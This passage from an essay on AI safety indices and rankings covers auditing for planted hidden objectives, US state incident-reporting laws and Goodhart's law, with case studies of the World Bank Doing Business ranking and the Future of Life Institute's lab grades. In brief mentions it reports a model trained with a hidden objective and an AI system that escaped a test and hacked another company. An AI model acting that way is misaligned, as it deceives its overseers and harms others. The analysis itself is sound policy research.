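A stricter test would use a model in which the organisers had planted a flaw. Medical laboratories already take a similar test when they analyse samples whose contents only the organisers know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

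If national institutes took the same test, the results could support a pass mark, and perhaps a ranking if there were enough planted flaws. Institutes would have to take it without knowing which models contained flaws, or they would search those models harder than usual. The test would measure only whether an institute can find a problem, not whether its government can make a company fix it.

### Reports and audits that the law requires

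Three American states have passed laws that will produce more regular evidence about labs. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, describes the duties in New York and California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains the audits in Illinois.

| State | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
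| New York | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo an independent audit every year | 2028 |

These duties apply to several labs at once and use common definitions, so they avoid some of the problems of press reports and voluntary surveys. Labs can also be scored on whether they meet the deadlines. But the first big test of California's law was discouraging. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the official data can omit an AI system that escapes a test and hacks another company.

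Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. A lower reporting threshold would produce many more reports, including reports of near misses. These are more useful for learning than disasters because they happen more often. However, the counts would also depend more on how hard each lab looks for incidents. The time limit starts only when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab whose monitoring is too poor to detect any could still meet every deadline.

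Outsiders will not be able to rank labs on these reports, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and its emergency services office will publish only an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may encourage labs to be frank. Regulators could still compare labs in private, or publish whether each lab had met its deadlines.

Audits are better evidence about labs that report no incidents, since an auditor can examine how a lab looks for incidents. An auditor with access to internal records could also check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers mostly have to take on trust. But a lab could choose a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor can see. It could also make its framework vaguer so that the audit is easier to pass.

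A clean audit could count as a pass if every auditor used the same standard. Without a shared standard, "passed" might mean different things at different labs, and only the detailed findings would be informative. A shortage of qualified auditors would also be a problem, because an auditor that worked for several labs could overlook the same weakness in all of them. Irregular's mistake affected tests at both Meta and Anthropic.

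## How governments and companies respond to being ranked

People who care about a score will look for ways to raise it, so rankings lead governments and companies to react to how they are measured. A lab that made its safety framework vaguer to pass an audit, for example, would be reacting to the measurement rather than the danger. Whether such reactions make anyone safer depends on what the score measures.

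### Four ways to raise a score

A government or company can respond to being ranked by becoming better prepared, improving only on the items the index measures, relabeling something it already has, or pressuring the people who compile the index. All the examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Response | Hypothetical example | Effect on preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | A government with a low score for emergency response hires a team that can reach every lab at any hour, and rehearses with it twice a year | Rises |
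| Improvement only on what is measured | A lab trains its model to refuse the exact requests in a public safety benchmark, but the model still answers when users reword them | Hardly changes |
| Relabelling | A ministry renames its cybersecurity office the "National AI Safety Institute" | Does not change |
| Pressure on the ranker | A government tells a think tank that it will cancel a grant unless the country's rank improves | Does not change |

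Some real cases are similar but not quite the same. Argentina's police unit earned credit in GIAIS because the compilers made a mistake, not because the government relabelled it. Mistral has publicly attacked the Future of Life Institute's method, but this is ordinary criticism that any ranked company should be free to make.

Goodhart's law is the best-known warning about reactivity. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in data usually breaks down once someone tries to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark in full. Most people know a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

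*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. Applied to an AI safety index, they would work like this:

- Regressional: a score is partly preparedness and partly noise, so the country in first place has probably been lucky as well as good. This happens even if nobody tries to cheat.
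- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at the extremes. A country's first ten AI inspectors may make it much safer, but a government chasing first place might hire a hundred and have nothing for most of them to inspect.
- Causal: well-prepared countries may tend to publish AI strategies, but publishing a strategy doesn't make a country well prepared.
- Adversarial: the ranked deliberately exploit the measure.

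How much damage this does varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, especially on how often very large discrepancies occur. If these are common enough, the highest scores may come mostly from the discrepancy. In an index, that could happen when one easy step earns many points, as Argentina's police unit may have in GIAIS. Index builders can reduce the risk by limiting how many points any easily faked item can add.

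### The Ease of Doing Business ranking

Researchers have measured responses to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index more carefully than anyone has measured responses to an AI index. The index ranked nearly 190 countries by how quickly and cheaply a company could comply with business regulations. The Bank began publishing the data in 2002 and a full ranking in 2006. It wanted governments to compete, and its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

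In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials of 26 countries discussed the index. Officials in half of these countries had publicly committed to reaching a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted to move from 109th to 40th, and Vladimir Putin had set Russia the goal of climbing from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

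More than 50 governments had reform committees that used the index's data. From 2007 to 2014, their countries made an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They also gained more from each reform, 1.03 places against 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms partly for their effect on the rank. (Governments keen enough to set up a committee may also just have been better at reform.)

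Doshi and colleagues compared the years before and after 2006 to isolate the effect of the ranking. They used four measures of how hard it is to start a business, with data from up to 134 countries. They controlled for each measure's value in the previous year, the size and growth of the economy, the type of government and World Bank loans. The table converts their estimates into approximate percentages.

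| Measure | Change from 2006, ignoring the existing trend | Change from 2006, allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −11% | −5% |
| Number of procedures | −3% | −2% |
| Days | −8% | −3% |
| Capital the founder must deposit | −10% | 0% |

Starting a business was already becoming easier, so the last column is the fairer test. Only the estimates for cost and procedures are statistically significant there, and only at the lenient 10% level. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest. The effects could add up over time, though, because each year's value depends partly on the previous year's. Under the same model, costs would eventually be about 15% lower.

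The main weakness of this comparison is that the Bank ranked all the countries at once, so any other worldwide change around 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking. But the estimates could also be too low, because the Bank had published lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, and some governments had probably started to react before the full ranking appeared.

Many officials said they wanted a better rank to attract investors. Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals to test whether investors care about rank. All of them saw the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also read that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. All three groups then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing.

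A rank of 30th produced ratings 1.1 points higher than a rank of 130th. Compared with giving no rank, a rank of 130th lowered the rating by about one point, while a rank of 30th raised it by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. Real investors know far more than five facts about a country, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, but it still suggests that rankings may mainly put pressure on those who do badly.

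### Better rules or better scores

India's government pursued its rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index more systematically than most. Narendra Modi promised to take the country from 130th into the top 50, and later into the top 30. State leaders agreed to a 98-point plan, and the central government ranked the states on how well they carried it out. Among other reforms, the government set out to cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. Officials also lobbied the Bank for a better score. India later rose 30 places in one year and entered the top 100.

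A shorter registration process helps anyone starting a business, provided it is shorter in practice. Doshi and colleagues cite earlier research that compared the index with surveys of firms and found that its ratings of formal rules were largely unrelated to firms' experience. In some countries ranked low for construction permits, firms got permits faster than in higher-ranked countries.

*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's own evaluation, studied ten countries in depth and found mixed results. In several, the ranking led to reforms that could not raise the country's score. Morocco's reform committee went on to tackle problems the index did not cover, and Indonesia changed more than 70 laws, many of them outside the index's scope. This is probably the best evidence that a ranking can start real improvement, although it comes from case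 studies with no comparison group. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the government's agenda stayed limited to what the index measured.

The evaluators also reviewed ten memos in which the Bank advised governments on raising their scores. The memos gave practical advice but rarely drew on other sources, so they risked missing a country's most serious problems. In one country, the government thoroughly simplified its construction permits, but businesses said they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe. An AI index could fail in the same way if a country adopted a model law on incident reporting but companies knew that nobody would read the reports.

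### Pressure on the ranker

The World Bank ended Doing Business because of internal problems. Staff reported irregularities in the data in June 2020, and the Bank paused the series. That December, it announced corrections for four countries and said it still planned to publish the next edition (World Bank, 2020). Nine months later, it discontinued the report (World Bank, 2021).

On the same day, the Bank released *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees.

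In October 2017, the final draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's rank, and the Bank's leaders were trying to raise more capital from its members, including China. Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to recalculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution.

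Staff eventually changed three data points. They chose one of these, the credit for a law on secured loans, partly because experts disagreed about the law's effect. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. The investigators found no proof that the president had ordered improper changes. Georgieva denied asking an adviser, Simeon Djankov, to get involved, but the investigators found it more credible that she had.

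For the 2020 report, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was buying advice from the Bank, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Djankov, by then a director, also told staff not to count some of Azerbaijan's reforms because he distrusted its government, although a check had confirmed most of the data. As a result, Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place on the list.

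Machen and colleagues did not accuse any government of misconduct and regarded officials' interest in their countries' ranks as legitimate. The trouble came from the Bank's own interests, since it needed the goodwill of powerful members and sold advice to countries it ranked. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 report, had already warned that the rankings were easy to manipulate. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he says later events confirmed this concern.

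Compilers of AI indices make judgement calls that are just as easy to manipulate, such as whether a draft law counts or how much credit a new institute deserves. Where scores are close together, as in the middle of GIAIS, a small change can alter the ranking. Compilers can protect themselves by publishing the evidence behind each score, writing down their rules beforehand and taking no money from those they rank.

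### When public ratings improve results

Organisations that no government controls also react to rankings. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, and described two mechanisms. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps meaningless fall in rank sends good applicants elsewhere, so the school is actually weaker the next year. The second is commensuration, which turns different qualities into a single number and makes small differences look important.

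Law schools responded to rankings by spending more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, where the ranking did not count their scores at the time. A low safety grade could become self-fulfilling if it discouraged safety researchers from joining a lab that needed them.

Other ratings have done more good. In *Report Cards* (2017), Andrabi, Das and Khwaja describe a randomised experiment in 112 Pakistani villages. Parents in half of the villages received report cards with test scores for their children and the local schools. Test scores in those villages rose by 0.11 standard deviations, and private schools cut their fees by 17%. The cards reported something close to what parents wanted, and parents could respond by changing schools or bargaining over fees.

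Apparent successes sometimes disappear when researchers re-examine them. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with better data and found that the grades did not explain the fall. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall afterwards.

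Unlike the Pakistani report cards, an AI safety index mostly measures policies and institutions rather than results, and few people choose an AI model by its maker's safety grade. Investors, regulators and job applicants might act on the grades, but it is hard to tell how many do.

### Who answers the institute's survey

Labs' reactions are easiest to see in their responses to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies at first showed little or no interest in taking part. By the third edition, in December 2025, five of the eight graded companies answered, which Cumming described as a first. In the fourth, in July 2026, five of nine answered.

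Participation grew after the early editions but then stopped growing, because Meta joined in July as xAI dropped out. xAI had just received a D, and the Future of Life Institute says this was the first time it had failed to respond since the first edition. A poor grade may push one company to cooperate and another to withdraw, but two companies are too few to show which response is more common.

Tegmark sees the responses as a sign that companies care, and says the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". That may be true, since somebody at each company has to find answers to 35 safety questions and might discover that the company has no good answer to some. But he has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no example of a decision that changed. Answering also earns credit in the index, so a company might respond only to raise its grade.

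### New frameworks and old pledges

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. Meta's gives more detail on how the company identifies risks. The institute had marked all five down and told them how to improve, so it may have contributed to these changes.

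However, the institute itself notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. A rough way to separate the effect of the grades from that of the law is to look at companies that were also graded but faced less of this legal pressure. In December, the institute had also given poor grades to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are based in China. They had the most to gain from publishing a framework, but none had published a full one by July. xAI, meanwhile, expanded its framework during the period when it stopped answering the survey, which would be strange if it was trying to please the institute.

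The law therefore looks like the more important cause, at least for frameworks. The evidence is weak because it covers only eight companies, and Chinese labs may care less about an American nonprofit's opinion. Mistral doesn't help separate the two causes, because it had no framework in July but also had no earlier grade to react to.

Lawsuits also make it hard to credit the index for changes at a company. In December 2025, reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicide and psychosis among its users, but bereaved families were suing the company at the same time. If OpenAI did more, the lawsuits could have been the reason. A better test would check whether labs made the changes the institute recommended more often than similar changes it did not recommend.

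The evidence on pledges to pause development is less encouraging for the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute's top four companies, all weakened or dropped such pledges while it was grading them. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

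The labs lost little in the ranking by retreating. Anthropic kept its C+, and OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points. If reviewers weight the indicators equally within each domain, a company that lost all credit for its existential safety strategy would lose at most 0.18 points. Losing all credit for one of the four safety framework indicators as well would double the maximum loss to 0.36 points, still less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

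The grades may still have had some effect. The labs might have retreated further without them, and there are no ungraded leading labs to compare them with. But the grades were evidently too weak to make the labs keep their pledges under competitive pressure. Rewarding pledges and then barely penalising their withdrawal also risks giving a lab credit for a promise during the years when keeping it requires no sacrifice.

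### Advice on how to score better

The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". The online edition of its index lists about 30 recommendations, and companies could satisfy about 12 of them by publishing or rewriting a document. For example, it advises four companies to publish a full safety framework and four others to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable.

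These documents can be useful because a measurable threshold lets outsiders see whether a lab has crossed it, and a lab that writes a framework has to decide who is responsible for what. But a company that wants a better grade as cheaply as possible could hire a consultant to write one. If Mistral published a framework that earned the same C− as Meta's, its overall score would rise by 0.17 to 0.28 points, enough to pass DeepSeek even if nobody at Mistral ever used the framework.

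The institute also advises Mistral to improve its results on safety benchmarks. Mistral might do this by making its models safer in general, or by training them on questions like those in the tests. Keeping the benchmark questions secret would make that kind of training harder.

Some of the other recommendations would take much more effort. xAI would have to build a substantial safety team, and OpenAI's leaders would have to give up their power to override the company's safety advisers. These changes would probably do more for safety than another published document, but companies are also least likely to make them for the sake of a grade. The institute could encourage them by giving a lab full marks for a policy only if the lab can show it has used that policy.

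### Governments and their AI ranks

Governments already treat AI ranks as achievements, as Ukraine's digital ministry did when the country rose in the Oxford Insights index. They also use ranks as targets. Saudi Arabia's 2020 national strategy for data and AI aims to put the country among the world's top 15 in AI by 2030. We can't tell from either example whether a ranking changed what the government did. A ministry can be pleased with a rank it made no special effort to achieve, and Saudi Arabia had economic reasons to invest in AI anyway.

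Governments that wanted to climb the rankings would have some easy ways to do it. In GIAIS, joining one more of the ten listed international activities would add about 1.7 points to a country's score, if all pillars and all activities count equally. Joining three more would then raise the country in 26th place from 23.9 points to 28.9, more than the country in 13th place scored. Hiring people to test AI models would add nothing unless they worked for an institution that the compilers recognised.

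Some figures from GIRAI may be signs of this kind of behaviour. Adeleke and colleagues found that 78% of the cases in which a Global South country had a framework involved a non-binding one. Written policy can clearly grow faster than enforcement, but rankings need not be the reason. A guideline is quicker to write than a law, and a government that doesn't yet understand a technology may be wise to start with a guideline.

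AI rankings probably also have less influence than Doing Business had. Doshi and colleagues counted online media mentions of eight business indices between 2010 and 2017, and Doing Business received 65% of them. The World Bank also funded and staffed it. No AI index has a comparable position, so a government can quote whichever ranks it well. An American official can cite the country's first place in the Oxford Insights index without mentioning GIRAI. This weakens the pressure on governments to improve, but gives them less reason to game any single index.

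Researchers could use GIRAI's two editions for a first test of whether governments write policies to improve their scores. They could compare topics that GIRAI has scored since 2024 with topics it added in 2026. If new frameworks appeared faster on the older topics, and faster in countries whose governments talk about their rank, the ranking would be a likely cause. Researchers could then check how many of those frameworks came with a budget and staff.
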